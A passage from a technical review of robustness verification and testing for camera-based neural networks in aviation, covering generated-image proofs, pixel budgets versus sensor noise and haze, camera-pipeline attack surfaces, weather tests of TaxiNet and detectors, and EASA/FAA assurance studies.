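| Original GAN from 2021 | 2,760,000 | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Small copy used in the 2021 proof | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| New generator, smallest | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
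| New generator, largest | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |

The new generator is more accurate and a fifth of the size, which should also make it easier to verify. But Akinwande and colleagues did not repeat the taxiing proof with it. They tested their verification procedure on the car-braking problem, where Cai and colleagues had left 3,868 of 10,000 cells inconclusive. Using Cai and colleagues' generator, they proved all but one of those cells safe and found a failure in the other. This took 1,043 GPU-hours in total. Many of the inconclusive taxiing cells may also be safe.

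Larger images have so far appeared only in other tasks. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, verified controllers with 96 × 96 greyscale images on a car-braking system and three standard control exercises, such as balancing a pole. They removed the generator's latent numbers, arguing that these make it draw many images that the camera never produces. Compared with a GAN, this narrowed the bounds on how safely the system behaves by a factor of 1.9 to 69. But a generator without latent numbers draws only one image for each state, so the proof does not cover a change in lighting or a different stretch of runway.

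Diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise, are the obvious candidate for more realistic images. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, tried one on a taxiing task (called landing in the abstract), again with 8 × 16 images. The controller trained with a GAN performed better and had stronger safety guarantees than the one trained with the diffusion model. Images this small leave little room for added realism, so the comparison may not hold for full camera frames. Their drone experiment used 64 × 64 images from a GAN, which were visibly less precise.

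### Images that the generator cannot draw

All these proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce. Including images that the camera would never record makes the proof harder but doesn't invalidate it. But if the generator can't produce some images that the camera does record, the aircraft may fail in a state that was proved safe. Gaps in the training data make such omissions likely. A generator trained on 200 metres of one runway, like that of Katz and colleagues, is unlikely to produce images of a crossing runway, one of the conditions in which TaxiNet failed.

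Katz and colleagues proposed measuring this gap with a form of recall, based on the distance from each real image to the nearest image the generator can produce. A large distance shows something the generator misses. A small distance is reassuring, but the proof covers the real image only if the distance is zero.

The held-out errors in the table measure the remaining differences. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an RMSE of 0.032 is about eight grey levels, slightly more than the seven that were enough in the stress tests. A generator's errors are not chosen to cause harm, so they should do much less damage than an attack of that size, but they are too large to dismiss without further argument.

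Ma and colleagues supply one by adding a margin. They assume that every real image lies within some distance ε of a generated one:

$$\max_{s,\,\omega}\;\min_{z}\;\big\|h(s,\omega) - g(s,z)\big\| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $h$ is the real camera, $s$ is the aircraft's state and ω is everything in the environment that affects the image. If this holds, a proof that covers every image within ε of the generator's output also covers the real camera's images.

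The assumption concerns the worst image, so no finite test can establish it. Ma and colleagues searched for the latent values that best reproduced each test image and found that the average squared error fell quickly as the number of latent inputs rose from 2 to 64. But a low average can hide a large error on a single image. If 999 images match perfectly and one, with a shadow across the centreline, has an error of 0.3, the average is only 0.0003. Adding latent inputs also gives the verifier more to bound.

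Their method includes a probabilistic guarantee, but it concerns starting states and not images. They draw $N$ random starting states, verify each one against all the generator's latent values, and count the number $V$ that are safe. With confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a new starting state is safe is at least

$$\frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

For their 2,000 starting states and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.03, so the guarantee is 97% even if all 2,000 pass. It still depends on the assumption about ε.

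The same reasoning could apply to the images. If 1,000 independent real images all lie within ε of the generated set, then with 95% confidence at least 99.7% of images from the same source do. This would put a lower bound on the generated set's coverage, but only for the airports, seasons and cameras that supplied the images. Consecutive frames from one taxi run would not count as independent.

Geng and colleagues compared behaviour as well as pixels by running each controller from 20 starting states, once with images from the original environment and once with generated images. The paths differed by less than 1% of the range of states in the three control exercises and by 4.45% in the braking system. On a runway 20 m wide, 4.45% would be about 0.9 m. Unlike pixel distances, this comparison ignores background differences that the controller doesn't use. However, it measures only average differences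 on the runs tested, and engineers would have to repeat it after any change to the controller. Geng and colleagues also trained the generator to produce images that lead to the same control actions as the original images, so it may be less accurate for a different controller.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) does without generated images. It measures the perception network's errors in offset and heading on the same taxiing problem, then finds the starting states from which errors of that size could push the aircraft off the runway. Including a larger share of the measured errors makes the guarantee more conservative. The method doesn't depend on generated images being realistic, but an unfamiliar scene could still cause an error larger than any in the data.

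### The opposite fault of pixel budgets

Supporters of generators can reply that pixel budgets also have a problem with realism. If each pixel of an 8 × 16 image can change by up to one grey level in either direction, there are about 10⁶¹ possible images. Nearly all of them are the original with faint speckle, and a camera would record only a tiny fraction. The verifier has to rule out a failure on every one, yet the set excludes even a slight change of heading.

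This is a good reason to prefer generated images for questions about ordinary taxiing. But the set of images within a pixel budget always contains the recorded image, which a generator can't guarantee, so a proof over that set doesn't depend on a learned model of the camera. The proof also covers deliberate attacks within the budget.

The margin ε in the method of Ma and colleagues combines the two sets by allowing each pixel in every generated image to vary slightly. It would cover small generator errors and faint sensor noise. However, it makes all 128 pixel values uncertain again at every control step, in addition to the state and latent inputs, which the generator was originally meant to avoid. For a 1024 × 1024 colour frame, it would add 3.1 million uncertain values per step.

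## Converting pixel budgets into light, paint and haze

A margin of ε around an image is useful only if ε is at least as large as the changes that real cameras and real weather produce. On pixel values from 0 to 1, multiplying an ℓ∞ budget by 255 converts it to grey levels. An ℓ2 budget also depends on how many values change. If $n$ values all change by the same amount, each can change by

$$\frac{255\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ grey levels}$$

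### Published budgets in grey levels

| Published budget | Where the change falls | Grey levels per value |
|---|---|---|
| Runway box proofs, ℓ∞ = 0.0004 | Anywhere | 0.1 |
| Runway keypoint proofs, ℓ∞ = 10⁻⁸ | Anywhere | 0.000003 |
| Street-scene certificates, ℓ2 = 0.1 | Whole 1024 × 1024 colour image | 0.014 |
| Attacks on LipSSD, ℓ2 = 1.0 | Whole 1024 × 1024 colour image | 0.14 |
| Attacks on LipSSD, ℓ2 = 1.0 | A runway 3 km away (690 values) | 10 |
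| Attacks on LipSSD, ℓ2 = 1.0 | A block of 10 × 10 pixels | 15 |

Lébé and colleagues state that their pixel values run from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues give no scale for the box proofs, but 0 to 1 is the common scale that would make their budget largest. A budget of 0.0004 would be 0.1 grey levels on that scale, but only 0.0004 grey levels if their pixels ran from 0 to 255.

For pixels brighter than an eighth of full scale, the keypoint budget is smaller than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers, which is more than 10⁻⁸. The proved range for such a pixel therefore contains no other value that the computer can store.

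The ℓ2 budget of 1.0 is large for a distant runway, though it changes each pixel very little when spread over the whole frame. If the runway is 30 grey levels brighter than the grass, replacing all of it with grass takes an ℓ2 change of about 3.1, so an attacker with a budget of 1.0 can remove about a third of the contrast.

The 8-bit image format limits the attacker, however, because a change of 0.14 grey levels rounds back to the original value. With a budget of 1.0, an attacker who has to deliver an 8-bit image can change at most 65,025 of the 3.1 million values, by one grey level each. The LipSSD experiments allow changes of a fraction of a grey level, so the attack scores may overstate what such an attacker could do.

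### Noise that every camera adds

Rounding alone exceeds most of these budgets. When a camera rounds a brightness to the nearest grey level, the error is between −0.5 and 0.5 grey levels, with a root mean square of $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.29. Over a 1024 × 1024 colour image, that gives an ℓ2 size of about 2.0, which is twice the LipSSD attack budget and 20 times the street-scene radius. The largest single error, half a grey level, is five times the noise budget of the box proofs.

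Photon noise is larger still. Light arrives as separate photons, so a pixel that collects $N$ electrons on average varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ from one exposure to the next. A half-full pixel with a capacity of 10,000 electrons varies by about 71 electrons, or 1.8 grey levels if the output is proportional to the light. If the noise is independent for all 3.1 million values, its ℓ2 size is about 12.5, and the largest error in the frame is around nine grey levels.

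Networks still tolerate such noise in practice because it is random. If $g$ is the gradient of the output, a small image change δ moves the output by about $g \cdot \delta$. The worst change of ℓ2 size $r$ points along $g$ and moves the output by $r\|g\|_2$. Noise that is independent across pixel values, with standard deviation $s$, moves it by only about $s\|g\|_2$, whatever the size of the image. For photon noise, $s$ is 1.8/255, or 0.007, so the noise typically moves the output about as much as a worst-case change of ℓ2 size 0.007, although its actual ℓ2 size is 12.5.

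A certificate with a radius of 1.0 doesn't cover this noise, since the noisy image lies far outside the certified set. But a known Lipschitz constant $L$ supports a different guarantee. For Gaussian noise, the probability that an output strays more than $t$ from its average over the noise is at most

$$2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{t^2}{2L^2s^2}\Big)$$

With $L = 1$ and $s = 0.007$, the chance that the output differs from its average over the noise by more than 0.03 is at most about 0.02%. The formula does not usefully limit the gap between that average and the output for a noise-free image, but camera images always contain noise.

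Noise does not erase an attack, either. If a change in the scene brightens a pixel by 0.14 grey levels, a camera with noise of 1.8 grey levels becomes slightly more likely to round that pixel up. Over millions of pixels, these small shifts in probability have almost the same average effect on the output as the original pattern.

### Haze and exposure

Haze scatters light away from the camera and adds light of its own. The standard exponential law gives the brightness of a pixel as

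$$I = A + e^{-3.912\,d/V}\,(J - A)$$

where $J$ is the brightness in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the haze itself, $d$ is the distance and $V$ is the visibility. The constant 3.912 comes from defining visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 2%. At a visibility of 10 km, an object 1 km away keeps 68% of its contrast and loses 32%. (Meteorologists also use a 5% threshold, which gives a loss of 26%.)

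Cohen and colleagues certified 82.5% of boxes for a contrast change of 1% and 38.1% for a change of 3%. At a distance of 1 km, haze removes only 3% of the contrast when visibility is about 130 km, and only 1% when it is nearly 400 km.

Their formula also differs from haze because it multiplies every pixel by the same factor, as a change in camera exposure does. A 3% change is about 1/23 of a stop, where one stop doubles or halves the light. Haze brightens dark surfaces. If the haze has a brightness of 0.8, the brightness of asphalt 1 km away rises from 0.3 to 0.46, or by about 41 grey levels, while white paint with a brightness of 0.8 doesn't change.

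The contrast changes covered by the proofs for the Airbus taxiing classifier are much closer to haze. The contrast formula of Elboher and colleagues matches the haze law for objects at a single distance if the brightness of the haze replaces the fixed mean μ. At 10 km visibility, an object 200 m from a taxiing aircraft loses only 7.5% of its contrast, and the network was verified as robust on 96% of the images for contrast changes of up to 10%. Verifying it again with μ set to the haze brightness would provide a guarantee about light haze at short range.

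Brückner and colleagues proved their YOLOv3 runway detector robust on 40 of 50 images at a contrast budget of 0.5. If that budget is also a multiplying factor, it is large enough to cover the 32% contrast loss at 1 km.

Haze reduces contrast more at the far end of a runway than at the near end, so a single contrast factor cannot describe the whole runway. When the visibility is 10 km and the near end of a 3,000 m runway is 1 km away, the near end keeps 68% of its contrast and the far end keeps 21%. On flat ground, the camera's position determines the distance to each visible point, so if the haze brightness is fixed, the visibility is the only unknown. A verifier could enclose the curve of each pixel's value against visibility between straight lines, as it does for a change in yaw, and prove a property for every visibility from 10 km upward.

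### Paint at different distances

The 10 m painted square from the patch calculations covers about 35 × 1.9 pixels from 1 km away, in a frame 4,096 pixels wide. That is about 200 colour values, and changing them all from black to white gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of about 14, far beyond any certified radius.

Shrinking the frame reduces this number, because averaging blocks of $k \times k$ pixels divides the ℓ2 size of any change by at least $k$. At a quarter of the original width, the square's ℓ2 size is at most 3.5. If the paint falls within one row of pixels, the size is about 2.4, because the paint fills less than half of that row's height. White paint on asphalt has roughly half of full contrast, which reduces this to 1.2.

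The ℓ2 size also falls quickly with distance. On the 1024-pixel frame, even a full-contrast square has an ℓ2 size below 1.0 beyond about 1.8 km. At that range, the attacks on LipSSD had a larger budget than the paint would need and could change any part of the image, so a detector that withstands them should also withstand the paint, though failed attacks don't prove it. A certificate with a radius of 0.17, the larger of the two street-scene budgets, would cover the square only at distances of nearly 6 km or more.

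The averaging rule also helps the defender. A certificate with a radius of 1.0 on the shrunken image covers every change of up to 4.0 on the original, provided that the software actually averages the blocks.

### Where a per-pixel change could enter

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) follows an image through the camera systems of autonomous cars and rates published attacks under ISO 21434, an automotive security standard. An image from an aircraft camera goes through broadly the same steps, though the attacker's opportunities differ.

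| Stage | Effect on a fine pattern | Who could set individual pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | From 1 km, one pixel of a 1024-pixel frame covers ground about 1.1 m wide and 22 m long | Nobody at a distance, because the pixels cover different ground in every frame |
| Lens and window | Blur mixes neighbouring pixels | Nobody, since dirt or a sticker leaves a broad smudge |
| Exposure and readout | One setting brightens or darkens the whole image, and noise enters | Nobody, although flickering light can produce stripes if the sensor reads one row at a time |
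| Cable | None | Someone with access to the wiring |
| Demosaicing | The processor calculates two of each pixel's three colours from its neighbours | Someone who controls the processor |
| Compression | At the JPEG standard's example settings, the average of an 8 × 8 block can shift by one grey level | Someone who controls the software |
| Resizing | Averaging weakens fine patterns | Someone who controls the software |

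Kühr and colleagues give an attack on the camera cable their lowest risk rating. It could do serious harm, but it needs several pieces of custom equipment and access to within 0.1 m. Software attacks often require the attacker to break into another component first, but one of them still scores four out of five because it could do severe harm and an attacker with enough expertise can carry it out remotely without knowing how the system works. Most of the attacks they rate highest use projectors, lasers or other light sources, which change the image by far more than a few grey levels.

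Small patterns can survive a camera's optics and image processing. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021), Phan, Mannan and Heide trained a network to imitate an automotive image processor whose workings they could not inspect, then used the network's gradients to run PGD on the raw sensor image. The resulting changes fooled the classifier 92% of the time when its images came from one chosen processor, and the method can leave the same classifier unaffected when they come from other processors. Altering a displayed scene to exploit a particular lens worked 90% of the time. Camera processing therefore cannot be relied on to remove these patterns, though an attacker has to know which camera is on board.

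Processing can also amplify a change before it reaches the network. A common tone curve raises brightness to the power 1/2.2, which enlarges small changes almost fourfold at 2% of full brightness and halves them at 80%. A certificate that covers a change of one grey level at the network's input therefore covers a change in light of only about a quarter of a grey level in deep shadow and about two grey levels in a bright area.

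Attackers can also exploit resizing. When simple bilinear interpolation shrinks an image 20-fold in each dimension, it reads only about four pixels from each block of 400. An attacker can therefore control the small image by changing about 1% of the original's pixels. Kühr and colleagues rate such scaling attacks as a medium risk. The runway proofs used heavily shrunken images, so a system built the same way should average whole blocks, which removes this weakness.

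An attacker who controls the cable or the software can write any pixel values, and would have a reason to stay within a tenth of a grey level only if a monitor checked for larger changes. Replaying a recording of a different landing approach would be simpler and could do more harm.

### The dispute over small-norm certificates

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) discuss the objection that a pixel budget is too weak, because real attackers can make larger changes, and too strong, because it assumes that attackers control every pixel. The researchers still regard robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement, because if an invisible change alters the answer, the network must be relying on something that a person would consider irrelevant. They add that a pixel budget is exact enough for a proof, whereas nobody can define exactly what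 "looks the same to a person" means.

They also argue that methods built for pixel budgets carry over to other image changes, and the aviation work supports this. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* criticises pixel budgets for covering only a narrow range of image changes, yet its camera-motion proofs rely on a verifier originally built for such budgets.

The evidence that small-norm robustness predicts robustness to real changes is weaker. Mangal and colleagues cite work in which networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on images where they were locally robust, and in which greater accuracy allowed stronger safety proofs for the whole system. That would matter for aircraft, but it is a correlation. But for Boeing's keypoint network, fragility to noise was a poor guide to how it would respond to a uniform change in light. The verifier found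 harmful noise of at most 0.001 for eight of 20 images, yet 16 of the 20 withstood a brightness change 50 times as large.

Mangal and colleagues also claim that accuracy and robustness need not conflict in theory if images with different correct answers are at least 2ε apart. Erasing the runway at 3 km takes a change of 3.1, so the condition allows an ε of up to about 1.5. At 10 km visibility, haze cuts the runway's contrast from 30 grey levels to about nine. A change of less than 1.0 then erases the runway, so no detector could find it after an attack with a budget of 1.0. LARD's images show clear weather, but some of their runways may have similarly low contrast. If so, part of the damage in the LipSSD attacks was unavoidable.

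Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may provide "security theater". Their main objection is that a certificate for a system in use does not show whether the incoming image has already been altered. An attacked image can have a certificate for the wrong class. Certificates can also guide an attacker by showing where a search would be pointless, so Cullen and colleagues want only trusted users to see them. They also worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections.

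Both groups agree that if an attacker is limited to ε, and the received image has a certified radius of at least ε, the predicted class is the same as for the unaltered image. They disagree about how useful that guarantee is when nobody can enforce the limit. For an aircraft, haze and nearby paint exceed the limit, and an intruder in the data path has no reason to respect it.

Attackers can also target the certifying software. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* reports bugs in an earlier certifier, including one that affected networks with small weights. An attacker could have exploited that bug by publishing a network that appeared far more robust than it was.

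Small budgets cover some real events, but only inside the computer. Storing a pixel value as a 16-bit floating-point number instead of a 32-bit one changes it by at most 0.00024. That is within the noise budget of 0.0004, at which Cohen and colleagues certified 97.2% of the Reykjavík boxes. An engineer who made this change could use those certificates to show that the boxes stay accurate enough on the tested images. The certificates would not cover a switch to 16-bit arithmetic within the network.

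## Tests under weather, lighting and sensor degradation

Adversarial training could help with haze and changing light even where no certificate covers them, because a network trained to withstand small worst-case changes may also handle large ordinary ones better. The evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from small photographs.

### Fine detail and broad shading

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain the mixed results by spatial frequency. Adding ten grey levels to every pixel in a row is a change of the lowest possible frequency. Adding ten to one pixel, subtracting ten from the next and so on is a change of the highest. For a corruption $C$ of an image $X$, they measure the share of high-frequency energy as

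$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

where $H$ is a filter that keeps only the fine detail. Noise scores high on this measure. Fog and low contrast score low, because they mostly change the broad shading.

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns. This should improve accuracy under noise and reduce it in fog, and the results mostly matched that expectation. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five severity levels. AutoAugment trains the network on images altered by a varied mix of ordinary changes, here excluding brightness and contrast.

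| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 80.5 | 84.9 |
| Snow | 85.1 | 82.6 | 89.4 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | 96.4 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 94.6 |

The adversarially trained network is nine points worse on clean images, which accounts for several of its other losses. The gap is smaller under low contrast and exceeds nine points only in fog, where it reaches 17. However, averaging over severity can hide large losses at individual settings. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial training cut accuracy at the most severe contrast setting from 85.7% to 55.3%.

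Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog, but this lowered accuracy in the most severe fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. Frequency therefore doesn't fully explain robustness. They suggest that natural images carry most of their information at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore fine detail much more easily than broad shading.

The CIFAR-10 figures come from classifiers of 32 × 32 images in which the object fills most of the frame. A distant runway appears only as fine detail, so adversarial training, like certified training, might reduce accuracy more at long range than those figures suggest.

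### Detectors on degraded photographs

Recent detectors still do badly on degraded images. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), three YOLO versions and the transformer detector RT-DETR all scored steadily lower on COCO photographs as the corruption became more severe.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* tests 61 detectors and 76 segmentation networks under attacks and corruptions. Segmentation networks that resisted ℓ2 attacks better also tended to handle corruptions better, but the link was not strong. Almost every network failed completely under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, so those results could not show a correlation. The team concludes that work on one kind of robustness may not improve the other. However, the benchmark compares different designs and does not isolate the effect of adversarial training on any one of them.

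Attacks and degradation can also occur together. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports tests of five detectors on COCO images containing adversarial patches that had not been designed for detectors. The patches alone lowered mAP by three to four points, and patches combined with natural noise lowered it far more. YOLOv8's mAP fell from 36.7 on clean images to 33.4 with the patch and 15.9 with both. The comparison does not include noise alone, so the noise may have caused most of the larger drop by itself.

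### Intruder detection in simulated weather

Smyers and colleagues compared their baseline AVOIDDS detector, trained on all 64,800 training images, with one trained on only the 6,944 images taken in Palo Alto before 15:00 with little or no cloud. They tested each detector in 8,640 simulated encounters, 30 for every combination of cloud, region, time and aircraft type. Every encounter would have ended in a near mid-air collision if the aircraft had taken no evasive action.

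| Condition | mAP, broad training | Near collisions | mAP, narrow training | Near collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.866 | 14.3% | 0.764 | 16.5% |
| Clear sky | 0.856 | 15.8% | 0.687 | 18.8% |
| High cirrus | 0.900 | 13.4% | 0.827 | 15.3% |
| Broken cloud | 0.888 | 14.6% | 0.826 | 15.6% |
| Stratus | 0.783 | 14.2% | 0.684 | 17.4% |
| Palo Alto | 0.900 | 14.4% | 0.865 | 16.0% |
| Oshkosh | 0.813 | 14.0% | 0.772 | 15.7% |
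| Reno | 0.865 | 14.1% | 0.719 | 18.0% |
| Midday | 0.866 | 14.0% | 0.799 | 14.8% |
| Late afternoon | 0.846 | 14.9% | 0.657 | 18.1% |

Detection was harder in clear weather than under most kinds of cloud. Smyers and colleagues suggest that an intruder blends into the terrain when the air is clear, or that clouds provide a paler background. The narrowly trained detector's training images included clear skies only over Palo Alto and no broken cloud, yet it did worse under clear skies than under broken cloud. Unfamiliar terrain may have affected its performance more than the sky did.

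Weather noticeably affected the broadly trained detector's mAP but had almost no effect on collisions. mAP was 0.117 lower under stratus than under high cirrus, but the near-collision rates differed by only 0.8 points. With 1,440 encounters per cloud type, each rate has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so that difference could easily be chance. Oshkosh had the lowest mAP of the four regions and also the lowest collision rate.

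Distance probably explains part of this. In a head-on encounter the aircraft close at about 130 m/s, so an intruder first seen at 500 m is less than four seconds away. To gain 100 feet of vertical separation in that time, an aircraft would have to climb at about 1,600 feet per minute, which is faster than most light aircraft can. The detector's mAP was 0.979 for intruders within 150 m, where detection comes too late, and 0.714 beyond 500 m, where it is still useful. The images show the small aircraft at an average distance of 400 m, so the weather scores mostly measure detections that would come too late to help.

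Training on more varied images reduced near collisions from 16.5% to 14.3%, a difference too large to be chance. This training also used nine times as many images, so the gain may be due to quantity as well as variety. Neither of the two detectors compared had adversarial training.

### Finding and repairing failures in TaxiNet

Fremont and colleagues used the VerifAI toolkit to search for conditions in which Boeing's TaxiNet strays from the centreline. A short program described the conditions: any time from 06:00 to 18:00, six types of cloud, rain in a third of the runs, a starting position up to 8 m to the side of the centreline and 2,000 m along the runway, and a heading up to 30° off course. X-Plane simulated 30 seconds of taxiing for each sample.

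An aircraft that starts 8 m to the side cannot meet Boeing's 1.5 m limit at first, so the team counted a run as successful if the aircraft came within 1.5 m in the first ten seconds and stayed there. TaxiNet succeeded in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

The team plotted the results against each condition to find the causes of the failures. The network failed consistently in the early morning and did well in the late morning. At 08:00 it performed much worse under dark stratus than under a clear sky, but at 14:00 it performed worse under the clear sky. The team suspected the aircraft's shadow, which crosses the picture on sunny afternoons. They repeated the clear-sky runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. When the team gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, every failed run they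 repeated succeeded, so the network was at fault rather than the controller.

This diagnosis is more useful than a certified brightness range, which covers a uniform change in light but not a sharp-edged shadow.

The team then trained new versions with the same number of images as the original:

| Training images | Successful runs | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
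| Random samples of the full range of conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spaced samples of the same range | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the runway's start and the crossing runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the gain came from covering the full range of conditions; concentrating on known failures added little. The last version rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it still typically strayed several metres there and did worse than the other new versions along the rest of the runway. Training an existing network further on the failures was less successful. Further training on 20% more images of the crossing reduced one version's success rate from 82% to 73%, while the same number of general images raised it to 85%.

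The new training images came from the same simulator, runway and range of conditions as the test runs. The 86% therefore measures how well the network handles conditions it was trained on, and is weak evidence of how it would perform at an unfamiliar airport or in a kind of weather that the program left out. Fremont and colleagues call a 14% failure rate clearly inadequate for a safety-critical system.

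### Runway images in bad weather

There is less evidence for runway detectors. Bougacha and colleagues limited LARD 2.0 to ideal weather, partly because some of its image sources cannot render clouds or night, and they report no results on real or difficult images. They plan to use the two flight simulators to vary cloud, lighting and season. The first version of LARD included a small, hand-picked set of difficult real images.

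The comparison of image sources shows that variety helps: a detector trained on all five sources had the best average score, and leaving out any one lowered it. But images from different renderers are a poor substitute for images showing different weather.

### Mapping the light in which a landing works

Another approach leaves the network as it is and works out the conditions in which the whole landing system is safe. A perception contract states how wrong the position estimate may be at each point of the approach. If $o(x,e)$ is the estimate when the aircraft's true state is $x$ and the lighting is $e$, the contract is a set $M(x)$ with two properties:

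- **Conformance:** $o(x,e)$ lies in $M(x)$ for every state and every permitted kind of lighting.
- **Correctness:** the aircraft lands safely whenever its estimates stay inside $M(x)$, however they vary within it.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds such a contract for a simulated landing system in which a U-Net finds runway keypoints and a solver computes the pose. The aircraft begins its approach 2.3 km out and 120 m up. The software samples about 40,000 combinations of position and lighting, fits a typical estimate for each position, and sets a margin around it wide enough to include a chosen share of the samples. It then computes every path the aircraft could take with errors inside that margin. If any path leaves the permitted corridor, the software removes the lighting conditions with the largest errors, divides the starting positions into smaller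 groups, and repeats the analysis.

After 12 rounds, the remaining conditions formed an irregular region. The software had removed much of the range of light levels below 0.6 and above 1.15, in simulator units where 1.0 is normal. It had also removed nearly normal light, from 0.95 to 1.1, when the sun was at 0.25 to 0.4 radians to the runway, because glare hid the keypoints. At the same sun angle, the system worked in light of only 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun made up for the dimness. Testing brightness and sun angle separately would have missed both effects.

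The proof of a safe landing requires every estimate to stay inside the contract, but only 92.4% of the samples did. In 30 simulated landings under permitted lighting, 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates stayed inside, so roughly 14 per landing did not. All 30 landings still met the safety limits, though one left the set of paths that the software had computed as possible. Under the lighting that the software had excluded, eight of ten landings failed. The map separates good conditions from bad ones fairly well, but it is not a proof about the real network. The simulated aircraft flew at only 10 m/s, far slower than a real aeroplane on approach, which gives the controller more time to recover from a bad estimate.

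The team tested the same method on a drone flying through gates in simulated fog and dim light. The safe conditions formed a compact region around clear air and bright light. All 20 test flights inside that region succeeded, and 19 of 20 outside it failed.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, replaced the corridor with a stability condition. They define a function $V$ that grows with the aircraft's distance from the planned path and its error in orientation. The contract is correct if

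$$\frac{dV}{dt} < 0$$

for every estimate the contract allows, at every state outside a target region in which the position error is at most 3.6 m. An aircraft outside that region must then keep moving closer to it. The software divides the states into small cells and uses CROWN to bound the rate of change in each. CROWN analyses only the equations of motion and the contract, so the size of the vision network doesn't matter.

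They applied this to the simulated lighting and to Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare with added snow and reduced light. They found a range of conditions that met the requirement for both. The conformance part is still statistical, as in 2023. To use such a map, an operator would also have to convert the simulator's light and snow levels into quantities that an aircraft or airport can measure.

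### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies trains the same runway or intruder detector with and without adversarial examples and compares the two in real weather of graded severity. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that the adversarially trained detector might do better with a noisy sensor at dusk but worse in haze. The aviation studies suggest that varied training images would help more than adversarial training, so such an experiment should include a third detector trained on simulated weather.

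Such a test would not need new methods. Many airports measure visibility along the runway, so a team could record repeated approaches to a few runways and sort the frames by visibility and distance. All three detectors could process the same recordings, so differences between flights would affect them equally. The team would also have to report clean scores, because a detector whose clean score is nine points lower can lose less in haze and still miss more runways.

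## Robustness analysis in the EASA and FAA studies

Before a camera network can guide an aircraft, its developer has to convince an aviation authority that it works as intended. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA have studied what evidence could do this, mostly in joint projects with companies. EASA and Daedalean published the first study, known as CoDANN, in March 2020, with Daedalean's landing system as its example. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, examined the company's traffic detector instead. (That project ended in 2021, and the 2024 edition adds an appendix on graphics processors.)

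The main result of the first study was a W-shaped development process. Aviation software traditionally follows a V-shaped one, from requirements down to code and back up through tests. The W adds steps for managing data, training a network and checking it, then converting it to run on the flight computer and checking it again. A developer therefore needs robustness evidence for both the trained network and the converted one.

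### Stability and robustness in EASA's terms

A consortium of Airbus Protect, the testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis compared definitions of stability and robustness in EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the two-year MLEAP project. In EASA's guidance, stability concerns regular inputs and robustness concerns adverse ones, including edge cases, outliers and adversarial examples. The ISO/IEC standards use "robustness" for both. Under EASA's definitions, a proof that a network tolerates two grey levels of noise could therefore support a stability claim if the noise comes from an ordinary sensor, or a robustness claim if it comes from an attacker.

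EASA also asks whether the training algorithm is stable, meaning that small changes to the training data do not produce a very different network. No certificate in the earlier sections addresses this, because each applies to one finished set of weights. Stability matters because, in the TaxiNet retraining experiments, a modest set of extra images could raise or lower the success rate, depending on what the images showed.

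The consortium sorts image changes into five levels: pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario. Most published robustness proofs for aircraft networks cover pixel-level changes, but the failures that Fremont and colleagues found in TaxiNet involved shadows and a second runway.

### The traffic detector

The detector in CoDANN II looks for aircraft that may carry no transponder. Ordinary software cuts each 4290 × 2800 pixel camera frame into 512 × 512 tiles for the network. Without overlap, each frame needs 54 tiles, each with 786,432 input values. The fastest published proofs for a 128 × 128 runway detector at a brightness budget of 0.1 took 191 seconds per image. Even at that speed per tile, one frame of the traffic detector would take almost three hours, and each tile has 16 times as many pixels as a runway detector image.

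The software also normalises each colour channel to a fixed mean and standard deviation before the network receives the image. If it does this using each frame's own mean and standard deviation, a uniform change in brightness or contrast has no effect on the network's input, provided that no pixel reaches black or white. Proofs about such changes would then be trivial. Noise would matter more, because if haze halves the contrast of the whole frame, normalisation restores the contrast but doubles the sensor noise.

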